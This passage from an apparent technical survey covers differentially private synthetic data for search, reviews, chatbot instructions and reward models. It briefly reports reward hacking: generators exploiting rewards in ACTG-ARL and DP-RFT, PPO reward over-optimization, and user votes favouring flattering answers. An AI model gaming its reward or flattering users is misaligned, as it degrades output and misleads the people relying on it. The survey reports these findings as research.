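Even a perfect NDCG score here would be weak evidence of satisfaction, because the matches in MS MARCO come from paid editors rather than from users' clicks. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) describe in *MS MARCO* how they took real users' questions from Bing's logs and retrieved about ten passages for each. The editors then wrote an answer and marked the passages they had used, but nobody asked the users whether those passages helped.

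The editors did not have to mark every useful passage, or the best one. Of the 6,980 queries in the development set, 94% have a single marked passage. In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to compare the marked passages with the top choices of a neural search system. The system's top choice differed from the marked passage for 5,112 queries, and the workers preferred the system's choice for 2,996 (59%) of them. NDCG would penalize the system in all of those cases. Small differences in NDCG are therefore weak evidence about which results people would prefer.

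The experiment shows that private synthetic queries can preserve much of the link between a question and a passage that answers it. But a reward model must compare two answers to the same query, and the wrong answers in this training are mostly passages on other topics. The retrieval model can learn to prefer a page about eggs to a page about mortgages without learning which pages about eggs users liked. Replacing the editors' matches with clicks would add users' choices to the data, but also the exposed documents and the usual bias towards top results. A generator could also take a rating as input, as some generators of synthetic reviews do, but the MS MARCO pairs have no ratings.

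### Later work on private queries

The closest follow-up, *SYNAPSE* (Chakraborty and Gupta, 2026), concerns AI agents that choose among thousands of software tools. In its scenario, several clinics' agents share a tool catalogue but cannot share patients' requests. As in the 2023 method, a DP-trained model writes a request from each tool's public description. The synthetic requests go into the search index alongside the descriptions, so a new request can match either.

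Their method also protects the choice of tool. It adds noise to the usage count of every tool in the public catalogue, then uses the noisy counts to decide how many requests to write for each tool. Half of the privacy budget goes to these counts and half to the generator. The guarantee covers a request and the tools that served it, but not everything one user contributed.

The experiments also test queries from a model that never trained on the private data, a comparison missing from Carranza and colleagues' main results. This shows what the private requests contribute beyond what any language model could guess from the descriptions. The table gives the percentage of requests for which a correct tool appeared in the top five, at ε = 4 for the private methods. Jina and Nomic are embedding models.

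| Requests added to the index | Tools with past use, Jina | Tools with past use, Nomic | Tools without past use, Jina |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.50 | 50.10 | 46.89 |
| Public model, same number for each tool | 41.22 | 51.73 | 53.15 |
| Public model, number set by noisy counts | 47.19 | 56.37 | 44.23 |
| Private model, number set by noisy counts | 57.35 | 60.23 | 44.28 |
| Real requests, no privacy | 58.89 | 57.85 | 48.95 |

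With Jina, the full method gained about 25 points for tools with past use. The public model with noisy counts accounted for about 15 of these, and training on the private requests added the other 10. So the private text carried useful information, but less than the total gain suggests. On a second catalogue, the full method gained only 3 to 4 points.

Popularity alone was also surprisingly useful. Adding the noisy counts to each tool's score, without synthetic text, gave 66.00% with Nomic, higher than any row in the table. But it lowered the result for tools without past use from 65.40% to 54.31%, while the full method lowered it only to 63.25%. Because of the noise, about 260 of the 1,602 tools that nobody had used also received synthetic requests at the settings chosen for Jina.

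Language models wrote all the requests in these tests, and the simulation used publicly known random noise, so its outputs have no privacy protection. The results suggest how the method might perform but don't measure how well it preserves real users' behaviour. The records list which tools served a request but not whether the user was happy with the outcome.

Carranza and colleagues had recommendations and advertising in mind as well as search, but they tested only search data. A comparable test of private synthetic queries for recommendations does not seem to exist yet.

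## Synthetic reviews with star ratings

Search data matches queries to documents but seldom records what users thought of the documents. Online reviews combine a customer's description of something, such as a restaurant or a book, with a star rating, so they have become the standard test of whether a private generator can produce text and ratings that match.

### Putting the rating before the text

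Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022) describe the usual method in *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*. They begin each real review with a control code, a short line such as "Business Type: Bar | Review Stars: 5.0", and fine-tune a language model on the result with DP-SGD. A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so with the code c in front of a review x, the model learns

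P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | x₁, c) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

The developer gets a synthetic five-star review of a bar by giving the model the same code and letting it write the text that follows. Each review comes with a rating, so nobody has to guess one afterwards.

The developer also has to decide how many reviews to request for each code. Yue and colleagues copied the exact proportions from the real data, a step the privacy guarantee does not cover. They acknowledge this and argue that protecting the proportions would have little downside. That seems right, because ten business categories and five ratings give only 50 counts, averaging 38,000 reviews each. Noise large enough to hide one review would barely change them.

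*Differentially Private Language Models for Secure Data Sharing* (Mattern, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a good review about a book:", instead of a code. Its labels are positive and negative rather than stars.

### Testing the ratings with a classifier

In the standard test, researchers train a classifier to predict the rating from the text of synthetic reviews, then measure its accuracy on real ones. The table shows the main results from 2022. Yue and colleagues had 1.9 million Yelp reviews of local businesses and generated 100,000 synthetic ones with GPT-2 Large. Mattern and colleagues had 5,000 film reviews from IMDb and 3,000 product reviews from Amazon, and used the largest version of GPT-2.

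| Reviews and label | Trained on real reviews | Synthetic, ε = ∞ | Synthetic, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, one to five stars | 73.3% | 70.9% | 69.4% (ε = 4) |
| IMDb, positive or negative | 90.9% | 89.2% | 89.1% (ε = 3) |
| Amazon, positive or negative | 91.2% | 89.2% | 88.5% (ε = 3) |

On Yelp, using private synthetic reviews lowered accuracy by four points, of which privacy noise accounts for only 1.5. At ε = 4, accuracy also rose with the generator's size, from 66.6% with the smallest GPT-2 to 69.4% with GPT-2 Large, whereas the retrieval models trained on private queries gained almost nothing from a larger generator.

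Training the classifier itself with DP-SGD on all the real Yelp reviews gave 70.1% at ε = 4, slightly better than training on the synthetic data. On the much smaller IMDb and Amazon datasets, this method did far worse than training on synthetic data, with 83.6% and 79.5% at ε = 3.

These results are good, but much of the signal may not come from the private reviews. Mattern and colleagues also trained generators on only 25 reviews at ε = 3, and their classifiers still reached 82.8% on IMDb and 85.2% on Amazon. A model can learn very little from 25 reviews through that much noise, and GPT-2 could already imitate how happy and unhappy customers write before it was trained on them.

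*ContinuousBench* shows that Yelp Polarity, which has only positive and negative labels, leaves little room to measure how much privacy protection reduces performance. A model trained on the real reviews scored 3.0 points higher than one with no training on them, and results for private and non-private synthetic data were within 0.4 points of each other. A method could therefore lose most of the information in the private reviews and still score well.

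Average accuracy also doesn't show which opinions disappear. Yue and colleagues added differently worded invented reviews to the Yelp data, all mentioning Van Gogh paintings in a restaurant. With 100 such reviews, the private generator never mentioned the paintings. With 1,000, it produced ten mentions in about 1.9 million reviews. With 10,000, mentions were three times as frequent as in the training data. These differences would hardly affect a classifier's accuracy, because it can learn the language of five-star reviews from other examples. Yue and colleagues also found that strong privacy did the most harm to ratings and categories with few examples.

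### When the text contradicts its rating

A generator can produce a review that contradicts the rating it was given. Mattern and colleagues print a supposedly negative book review that ends with "a solid 5 stars", and a supposedly negative electronics review by a customer who is "very happy". They describe such errors as very rare but don't report a rate. They picked these examples by hand, from generators trained on only 25 or 50 reviews. Yue and colleagues print 15 randomly chosen reviews from each of three generators. Most match their star ratings, but one two-star review begins with praise for the food and "an amazing experience".

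Classifier accuracy detects these errors poorly. If 10% of positive and negative labels are swapped at random, the correct label is still the more common one for any given wording, so a classifier with enough data can learn almost the same rule. The swaps would affect a reward model more. If 80% of users prefer answer a to answer b, the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model is 1.39. Swapping 10% of the choices lowers the observed share to 74% and the gap to 1.05. The model still ranks the answers correctly but underestimates how strongly people prefer a. Errors concentrated in one topic or one rare rating would be worse, because they could reverse the ranking there.

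Mattern and colleagues tried to prevent mismatches by changing the training loss. For a review x with the correct instruction c, they minimize

NLL(c, x) − (λ/m) · Σ NLL(c′, x),

where NLL is the negative log-probability of the instruction and review together, the sum covers m wrong instructions c′, and λ is 0.2. The first term makes an enthusiastic review more likely after a request for a good review. The second makes it less likely after a request for a bad one. Unlike the contrastive loss for search, this loss depends on only one private record at a time, so ordinary DP-SGD works. But the paper reports no comparison without the extra term, so it is unclear how much the change helped.

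*ACTG-ARL* provides better evidence for a newer remedy. Its private generator produced realistic text but followed the requested attributes poorly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded following them improved control, but the model learned to exploit the reward and its MAUVE score collapsed. The final method adds supervised training on examples that were each the best of several outputs. It followed the attributes as well as reinforcement learning alone, kept the original generator's realism, and improved classification.

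### Letting private reviews vote

Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights and a lot of computing time. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024) avoid both in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*. Their algorithm, Aug-PE, never trains a model on private text or shows it any. It works as follows:

1. Ask a language model to write reviews with a given rating and business category.
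2. For each private review with that rating and category, find the synthetic review with the most similar embedding and give it one vote.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every vote count and select synthetic reviews with high counts.
4. Ask the language model for variations on the selected reviews, then return to step 2.

One private review can change only one count by one in each round, so the noise can be modest. But it has to grow with the square root of the number of rounds, because every round reuses the private reviews.

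The rating goes into the prompt, as in Mattern's method, and the algorithm runs separately for each label. Real one-star reviews therefore vote only on synthetic one-star reviews. This should help remove mismatches between text and rating, because a cheerful one-star review will get few votes from real complaints. Like Yue and colleagues, Xie and colleagues assume that the labels are not private.

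Aug-PE was tested on Yelp reviews and on OpenReview, a collection of machine-learning paper reviews, each with a recommendation on a five-level scale from strong rejection to acceptance. The table gives the accuracy of predicting the star rating or recommendation using 5,000 synthetic Yelp reviews and 2,000 synthetic paper reviews.

| Training data | Yelp, ε = ∞ | Yelp, ε = 1 | OpenReview, ε = ∞ | OpenReview, ε = 1 |
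|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real reviews | 76.0% | 66.8% | 50.8% | 32.0% |
| Real reviews, same number as synthetic | 70.5% | 44.8% | 47.8% | 19.8% |
| Synthetic, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large | 70.4% | 68.7% | 42.9% | 32.1% |
| Synthetic, Aug-PE with GPT-3.5 | 67.9% | 66.8% | 43.5% | 43.1% |

For real reviews, the ε = 1 columns show the result of training the classifier itself with DP-SGD.

Reviews that GPT-3.5 wrote from the labels alone, before any voting, gave 62.3% on Yelp. The private votes at ε = 1 raised this by 4.5 points to 66.8%, so most of the result came from GPT-3.5's general knowledge. The fine-tuned GPT-2 Large did even better on Yelp, and at ε = ∞ its synthetic reviews were about as useful as the same number of real ones.

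On OpenReview, the reviews written from the labels alone gave 42.0%, and the votes added only 1.1 points at ε = 1. With a test set of 2,798 reviews, that difference could easily be chance. The fine-tuned GPT-2 Large fell from 42.9% at ε = ∞ to 32.1% at ε = 1, which is what a classifier gets by always guessing the most common recommendation. The privacy noise therefore removed nearly all the rating signal in its reviews.

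Much of the difference between the two datasets comes from their size. Yelp has 1.9 million private reviews voting on 5,000 candidates, an average of nearly 400 votes per candidate. At ε = 1, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 20, if δ is suitably small for the dataset. OpenReview has 8,396 private reviews voting on 8,000 candidates, an average of about one vote per candidate, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 12. This noise hides most of the counts, although a candidate that resembles many real reviews can still stand out.

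The paper recommendations are also harder to guess without the private data. *ContinuousBench* tested a one-billion-parameter model on the same task. The model's accuracy works out at about 33% without fine-tuning, compared with about 59% after training on real reviews. This gap makes OpenReview a much better test of a private method than Yelp Polarity.

Voting also depends on which reviews the embedding model places close together. Xie and colleagues tried six embedding models with GPT-2 on Yelp. Accuracy on the business category ranged only from 74.6% to 75.3%, but accuracy on the star rating ranged from 62.6% to 67.6%. If an embedding model places a positive and a negative pizza review close together, the votes reflect the topic but little of the rating.

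The problem appears to remain unsolved. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) groups the embeddings of private reviews into clusters, adds noise to each cluster's center and turns the noisy centers back into text. In predicting Yelp ratings from one to five stars, a classifier without privacy protection reached 63% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing. The private method scored lower than 63%, and the paper suggests that a better model for turning embeddings into text might close the gap. The 63% comes from a different test set, so it is not evidence that real reviews have become less useful since 2022.

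*Optimal Domain-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) adds guidance from public Google reviews to a voting method like Aug-PE, which reduced the root mean squared error of predicted Yelp stars at every ε tested. This metric suits ratings better than accuracy does because it penalizes mistaking five stars for one more than mistaking five for four. But if public reviews supply more of the rating signal, a good score is weaker evidence that the synthetic reviews preserved the signal from the private ones. *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2026) still uses the control-code method, again with GPT-2, on Yelp reviews divided among 100 simulated data holders.

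### Turning similarity into a reward

Aug-PE can only choose among texts that an unchanged language model writes. Two later methods train the model to write texts that score well. Their papers use terms from human feedback, such as "preference" and "reward", but the scores do not measure what any user thought of an answer.

In *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce POPri, a method for text stored on many people's devices. A server generates several texts for each prompt. Each device scores every text by its average similarity to the owner's private text, limits the overall size of its scores and adds noise. The server combines the scores and pairs the highest-scoring text for a prompt, as the preferred one, with a lower-scoring text, as the rejected one. It then trains the generator on these preference pairs with DPO.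 The privacy guarantee covers everything one user contributed.

*DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the noisy average similarity directly as a reward for reinforcement learning. It sets the reward to zero if a text fails to follow its prompt, as judged by GPT-4o and, for some datasets, a length check. Without this condition, on medical abstracts at ε = ∞, the generator learned to increase the texts' embedding similarity to the private ones at the expense of their usefulness. Average similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.56, but when a GPT-2 model was trained on the texts, its accuracy at predicting the next token of real abstracts fell from 38.3% to 36.9%.

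POPri and DP-RFT both work well for their intended purpose. On biology abstracts at ε = 1, POPri closed 68% of the gap in next-token accuracy between fully private and non-private training, compared with 52% for earlier synthetic-data methods. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, text from DP-RFT gave 45.0% next-token accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 43.5% for Aug-PE and 33.0% for the untrained generator.

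But a conversation that infuriated the user counts towards these rewards as much as one that delighted them. If many private conversations contain the same bad answer, the generator earns a higher reward for reproducing it. This is right for a synthetic log, which should include the failures, but using the same reward to train a chatbot to give better answers would be a serious mistake.

Averaging the similarities may also blur opinions. If every embedding has length one and similarity is the cosine of the angle between embeddings, a text's average similarity to n private records is

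(1/n) · Σ e(d)·e(xᵢ) = e(d)·ē,

where e(d) is the text's embedding and ē is the average of the private embeddings. Apart from the limits imposed for privacy, the reward then depends only on that average. A mixture of glowing and furious reviews could have much the same average as a set of lukewarm ones. Votes for the nearest text can distinguish the two cases, because glowing and furious reviews vote for different texts. Computing a separate reward for each star rating might solve this problem, but neither paper tests its method on ratings.

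### What carries over to feedback on chat answers

Reviews are an unusually easy case because the same person writes the text and gives the stars, and the text usually explains the stars. In a chat, the query "how long should I poach an egg?" is the same whether the user gives the answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Even the query and answer together may not reveal the rating, since the user may have wanted a shorter answer or known that this one was wrong.

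A developer could still use control codes by putting "thumbs down" before a query and its answer and training the generator on the whole record. The generator would then have to learn how disliked answers differ from liked ones. That difference may be a single wrong number in a long reply, which privacy noise can easily hide. The generator might also rely on its general knowledge and write obviously bad answers after "thumbs down", even if real users mostly disliked polite, fluent answers that were too long.

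General knowledge helps with reviews because angry words go with low ratings almost everywhere. But a developer needs the private feedback to learn whether one company's medical users prefer full answers or terse ones, as in the two worlds described earlier.

The synthetic reviews' codes give a category and a rating but no business, so a developer could learn that customers rate spas higher than hotels but not which of two hotels they preferred. Training a reward model requires the equivalent of the hotel comparison, which is knowing which of two responses to the same query users preferred.

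Yue and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a company's own logs, using a million pieces of written customer feedback on Microsoft products. They generated synthetic feedback from three attributes and trained a classifier to predict each one. They say such attributes can include satisfaction scores but do not name the three they used.

| Attribute | Number of classes | Real feedback | Synthetic, ε = ∞ | Synthetic, ε = 4 |
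|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 69.0% | 66.4% | 64.2% |
| A2 | 45 | 71.6% | 55.8% | 53.6% |
| A3 | 5 | 56.3% | 55.5% | 55.2% |

For the attribute with 45 classes, almost 16 of the 18 points lost were missing even without privacy noise (ε = ∞). Yue and colleagues blame the large number of classes and the smaller dataset. A weaker privacy guarantee would not have recovered most of the loss, so a developer who wants to attach detailed feedback to synthetic text should first check that the generator can do it without privacy noise.

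These customers were also describing their experience in their own words, as reviewers do. The results for reviews should therefore apply best to written comments, and to chats in which the user says in the next message what was wrong with the answer. They are much weaker evidence about clicks and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which don't include the user's reasons.

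## Synthetic instructions labelled after the fact

A company can generate only the queries and then collect new feedback on them, rather than generating the feedback too. Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, do this for chatbots. They replace users' real instructions with synthetic ones so that annotators never read the real ones. Models trained on the synthetic instructions do almost as well as models trained on the real ones, but neither are trained on users' opinions of the answers.

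### Why annotators are a privacy risk

Chatbot developers often send users' messages to annotators, who write good answers or compare the chatbot's answers. DP-SGD doesn't keep the messages private from the annotators, because it limits what the trained model can reveal, and the annotators read the messages before training starts.

Yu and colleagues looked for personal information in 12,472 instructions from Chatbot Arena Conversations, a public dataset from a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The publishers had already tried to remove every conversation containing personal details, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still flagged more than 6,000 pieces of text. Over 20% of the instructions contained at least one flagged piece. Many were false alarms, such as the names of characters in novels. In samples checked by hand, about 21% of the flagged names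 and 41% of the flagged job titles were sensitive, so the dataset probably contained well over a thousand sensitive details.

Annotators still read real chats. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, contractors summarize what the user wanted and then rate several answers from one to seven. OpenAI first filters the chats for names and contact details, but acknowledges that the filter can miss some identifying details. Fortune (2025) reported that contractors reviewing chats for Meta had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses.

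### Generating and resampling the instructions

The private data came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between real users and chatbots in 2023. Yu and colleagues discarded the chatbots' replies and kept only the user's first message from each English conversation. After they removed duplicates and inappropriate content, about 200,000 instructions remained, of which they used 180,000 for training. The method then has four steps:

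1. Fine-tune LLaMA 13B, a language model from Meta, on the real instructions with a close relative of DP-SGD, and sample a million synthetic instructions from it.
2. Compute an embedding of each synthetic instruction and group similar ones into 1,000 clusters.
3. Count how many real instructions fall nearest to each cluster, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 10 to every count.
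4. Sample synthetic instructions from each cluster in proportion to its noisy count.

The last three steps correct the mix of topics, because the generator writes too much about some and too little about others. The cluster with the most real instructions contained programming questions about Python, and the one with the fewest contained incoherent fragments, most of which the resampling removes. About 310,000 of the million synthetic instructions remained. Resampling cannot add a kind of question that the generator never produced.

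This correction adds very little privacy loss. Fine-tuning used ε = 5.94, and the noisy counts raised the total to 5.98. The algorithm counts the real instructions only once, whereas Aug-PE counts private reviews in every round. The total rises by less than the counts' own ε of about 0.4 because the privacy losses of separate noisy steps combine more like random errors than like a simple sum. The privacy guarantee covers a single instruction, not everything one user wrote.

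An average cluster holds 180,000/1,000 = 180 real instructions, and noise of 10 barely affects it. A small cluster can disappear.

| Real instructions in the cluster | Noise as a share of the count | Chance that noise removes the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 6% | almost zero |
| 50 | 20% | almost zero |
| 20 | 50% | 2% |
| 10 | 100% | 16% |
| 5 | 200% | 31% |

A cluster of ten instructions is no larger than the noise, which is as likely to double its count as to reduce it to zero. More clusters describe the topics in finer detail but leave fewer instructions in each. When Yu and colleagues tried between 100 and 2,000 clusters, similarity to the real data improved at first and then leveled off or declined.

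A low gradient clipping threshold also makes the synthetic instructions too short, because long instructions tend to have larger gradients and clipping reduces their influence the most. A developer could therefore lose some of the messages in which users explain their situation in most detail.

### Results with supervised fine-tuning

The main experiment used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every instruction, real or synthetic, and Yu and colleagues trained LLaMA models on the resulting pairs. GPT-4 then judged the models' answers to 800 real instructions held out for testing. The table gives each model's win rate, the share of test instructions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to that of a reference model, LLaMA 7B trained on FLAN, a public collection of standard language tasks. Each training set had 180,000 instructions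 except where marked.

| Training instructions | ε | Win rate, 7B | Win rate, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | ∞ | 68.9% | not reported |
| Real, direct private training | 5.94 | 60.7% | not reported |
| Synthetic, not resampled | 5.94 | 62.7% | 71.5% |
| Synthetic, resampled | 2.91 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Synthetic, resampled | 5.98 | 67.8% | 74.0% |
| Synthetic, resampled, 300,000 | 5.98 | 68.1% | 74.5% |

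In the paper's headline result, resampling raised the win rate by 8.6% in relative terms, from 62.7% with 180,000 instructions to 68.1% with 300,000. With equal numbers of instructions, the relative gain is 8.1%, or about five percentage points, so nearly all of the improvement comes from resampling. Resampled instructions at ε = 2.91 even beat instructions without resampling at ε = 5.94.

The gain was smaller for the 13B model with equal numbers of instructions, at 2.5 points. It was only 1.4 points for the 7B model on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 test instructions from public sources. That makes sense, because resampling matches the mix of topics in the private data, and AlpacaEval has a different mix.

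Direct private training did worst among the private methods. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because it must protect the answers as well as the instructions, and the answers are usually much longer. With synthetic instructions, the answers need no further protection because generating them is post-processing.

The best comparison for the loss due to privacy is between 68.9% with real instructions and 67.8% with the same number of synthetic ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers in both cases, so the 1.1-point difference measures how well the synthetic instructions replaced the real ones. Users' feedback was already missing from both.

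### The reinforcement-learning experiment

Yu and colleagues also tested their instructions in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They started with a version of Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned on public instructions and answers. They trained it using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

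For this training, a ready-made reward model with 304 million parameters, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2*, scored the answers to the synthetic instructions, and no human judged any of them. OpenAssistant had trained the model on four public comparison datasets, covering answers researched on the web, summaries, machine-written answers to instructions, and chatbot replies collected by Anthropic. Yu and colleagues say that the reward model should ideally be trained privately on users' instructions with human ratings, but that developing one would have cost too much.

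They compared five sources of instructions: real users, a generator without privacy protection, the private generator with resampling, the private generator without resampling, and FLAN. Each run used 300,000 instructions, so the run with real instructions had to repeat some. GPT-4 Turbo judged each trained model's answers against the starting model's on 800 real test instructions.

The paper reports these results only as curves. The reward and win rate with synthetic instructions closely followed those with real instructions throughout training, while FLAN did worse. Late in training, the reward kept rising but the win rate fell, both with real instructions and with private synthetic ones, a pattern called reward over-optimization. The model had learned to write answers that scored well with the reward model but that GPT-4 Turbo judged to be worse. Since real instructions led to the same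 decline, better synthetic instructions would not have prevented it, though a better reward model might have.

### Where the preferences come from

This method learns only the users' queries from a log, not the answers or feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo or Phi-1.5 supplies the answers. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, the judgments come from the annotators and models that produced OpenAssistant's four datasets.

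Cleaning the data also removed indirect feedback. Keeping only the first message discarded any later complaint about the answer. Removing duplicates hid cases where someone asked the same question again to get another model's answer.

In the earlier example, users in one world prefer full answers and users in the other prefer terse ones. This method would produce the same synthetic instructions in both worlds, and an annotator would give them the same labels, so the resulting reward model could not suit both groups of users.

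The effect on real preferences was testable in 2024. Chatbot Arena Conversations contains 33,000 conversations, each with two answers and the user's vote between them. Yu and colleagues used only its instructions, to search for sensitive text. Comparing the reward model's choices with the users' votes would have shown how often the two differed.

### The case for new labels

Losing the original feedback may be acceptable if the feedback was poor. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have little incentive to judge carefully. They model the probability that a user picks the first of two answers as

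1/2 + η·(p − 1/2),

where p is the share of the whole population that prefers the first answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random choices to 1 for careful ones. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, a user with η = 0.5 picks it only 65% of the time. To estimate η, they propose showing each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model more often, and the developer can discard the choices of the rest. But this could also discard a careful user who really does prefer the weaker model's style.

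Users' comments during a chat have a similar problem, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes them as a noisy learning signal.

Even careful users may reward answers that wrongly agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three language models to look for such answers. In Chatbot Arena votes, they were about 9 to 10 percentage points more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. A company that wants a less flattering chatbot therefore has good reason not to copy those votes. Project Lily's reviewers are working to make a chatbot less flattering, according to International Business Times Australia.

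But new labels can have the same flaw. The bias also appeared in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that OpenAssistant used for its reward model. Instructions to annotators are not always clear, either. One Project Lily reviewer said the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*.

A stronger argument for new labels is that old feedback is about answers from older models. A vote between two chatbots from 2023 may not help a reward model rank two much better answers from a current one. With synthetic instructions, a developer can generate new answers and collect new judgments whenever better models appear, without any further loss of privacy. This is also cheap, as Yu and colleagues paid about $80 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer 100,000 instructions.

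Model annotators have improved too. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models compared answers using nearly the same guidelines as human annotators, along with up to eight example comparisons. In the final stage, some of the models could search the web to check claims that a user might have believed without checking.

### How well outsiders agree with users

The main argument against new labels is that annotators lack the user's context. For example, when a user asks how to tell their manager they are leaving, the annotator doesn't know the manager. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which studies developers' messages to an AI coding assistant, similarly calls correctness "extremely challenging to evaluate" without fully understanding the user's intent and task. Its annotators tried only to judge whether the user seemed satisfied, and could give up after about three minutes.

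More context would help, but it would bring back the privacy problem. Project Lily's reviewers receive a summary of the user's past chats, sometimes including a location. A synthetic instruction has no real user, so a developer would have to invent the context too.

Annotators may also use context badly. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that human annotators considered about 20% of a user's known attributes relevant, while language models considered 40% to 60% relevant. Human ratings of personalized answers had a correlation of only 0.38 with those of Llama-3.3-70B.

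Some reported agreement rates are much higher. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators who compared pairs of answers to 300 prompts agreed with each other almost 80% of the time. They agreed with language models up to 90% of the time, and the models agreed with each other even more often. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) found that a model's ratings of user satisfaction matched those of human reviewers in over 87% of cases.

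These figures measure agreement among outsiders, so they may have little to do with what users want. If every annotator in the two-worlds example always chose the full answer, the annotators would agree with each other 100% of the time but with the users only 50% of the time, in either world.

Agreement is also much lower when annotators have to guess what would satisfy someone else. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators read two dialogues and chose the system they thought the user would find more satisfying. They agreed only 47% of the time, or 65% when neither called a tie. Language models agreed with the annotators somewhat more often, at 59% and 76%. The models may be good at predicting the typical outsider's guess, which could still be wrong about the user.

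In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each chatbot reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies. On a two-way scale, a language model matched the most common human judgment 93% of the time when all five agreed, but about 76% of the time when only two had chosen it. Model labels are therefore least reliable where people disagree, which is also where a user's own feedback would be most informative.

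Few studies compare outsiders' labels directly with those of the person concerned. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), people labeled the emotions in their own posts, and human annotators and language models then tried to identify them. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 (chance) to 0.45, where 1 is perfect. The models did better than the human annotators on most emotions. Judging an emotion in a post is different from judging an answer to a question, but the result is a reason not to assume that an outsider can recover what someone felt. It also suggests that a company might lose little accuracy by replacing hired annotators with a model.

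A company with logged votes could check this for its own users. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a way to decide whether a language model matches a single expert more closely than a non-expert human does. The company could treat the user as the expert and compare the user's votes with the choices of a model and of hired annotators. The annotators would have to read real messages, so the company would need consent from the users who wrote them. The model could judge other users' messages inside the company's own systems. One vote out of 10,000 changes an agreement rate by 0.01 percentage points, so the company could publish the result under DP with very little noise.

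## Private reward models trained on real comparisons

A company with a log of its users' choices between answers can train a reward model on those real comparisons instead of synthetic data, adding noise for privacy. Each choice stays attached to its query and answers, so almost all the loss from privacy comes from the noise. Direct private training is therefore a baseline for the other methods. If a reward model trained on synthetic data does worse than one trained directly under the same privacy guarantee, the difference comes from making the data synthetic.

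### Flipping labels at random

The simplest private method is randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 to reduce evasive answers in surveys. Each preference label keeps its true value with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips to the other answer with probability

γ = 1/(1 + e^ε).

The ratio of these probabilities is e^ε, the maximum DP allows, and the method needs no δ. The unit of privacy is one label.

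At ε = 1, 26.9% of labels flip. If 70% of users prefer answer A, the share of labels that favor A after flipping is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269, or about 59%. The company knows the flip rate, so it can correct for this. If q is the share after flipping, the estimate of the true share is

p = (q − γ)/(1 − 2γ),

which here gives (0.592 − 0.269)/0.462 = 0.70.

The correction is right on average, but dividing by 0.462 also makes the chance variation in q 2.16 times as large. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting this takes about 4.7 times (2.16²) as many comparisons. At any ε, the factor for a preference close to 50:50 is ((e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1))².

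| ε | Labels flipped | How a 70:30 preference appears | Comparisons needed for a near-even preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 51:49 | 400 times as many |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 55:45 | 17 times |
| 1 | 26.9% | 59:41 | 4.7 times |
| 2 | 11.9% | 65:35 | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 1.8% | 69:31 | 1.08 times |

Privacy noise increases the number of comparisons needed by a larger factor when preferences are lopsided, because the original labels vary so little. At ε = 1, measuring a 95:5 preference as precisely as without the noise takes about 20 times as many comparisons.

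At ε = 4, adding privacy barely reduces performance because more than 98% of the labels remain correct. This also means that anyone who reads a label can be almost certain what the user chose.

### Learning rewards from noisy labels

A reward model has to combine comparisons from many different queries. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, work out what privacy costs in this setting. They assume the Bradley–Terry model and a linear reward,

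r(x, a) = φ(x, a)·θ,

where φ(x, a) is a list of d numbers, called features, that a language model computes for query x and answer a, and θ is a list of d weights to learn.

As in the earlier example of swapped labels, random flips shrink the apparent reward gap, here from 0.85 to 0.37 for a 70:30 preference at ε = 1. Chowdhury and colleagues correct this by changing the training loss. If the flipped label favors a over b, the loss is

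−(1 − γ)·log P(a preferred to b) + γ·log P(b preferred to a).

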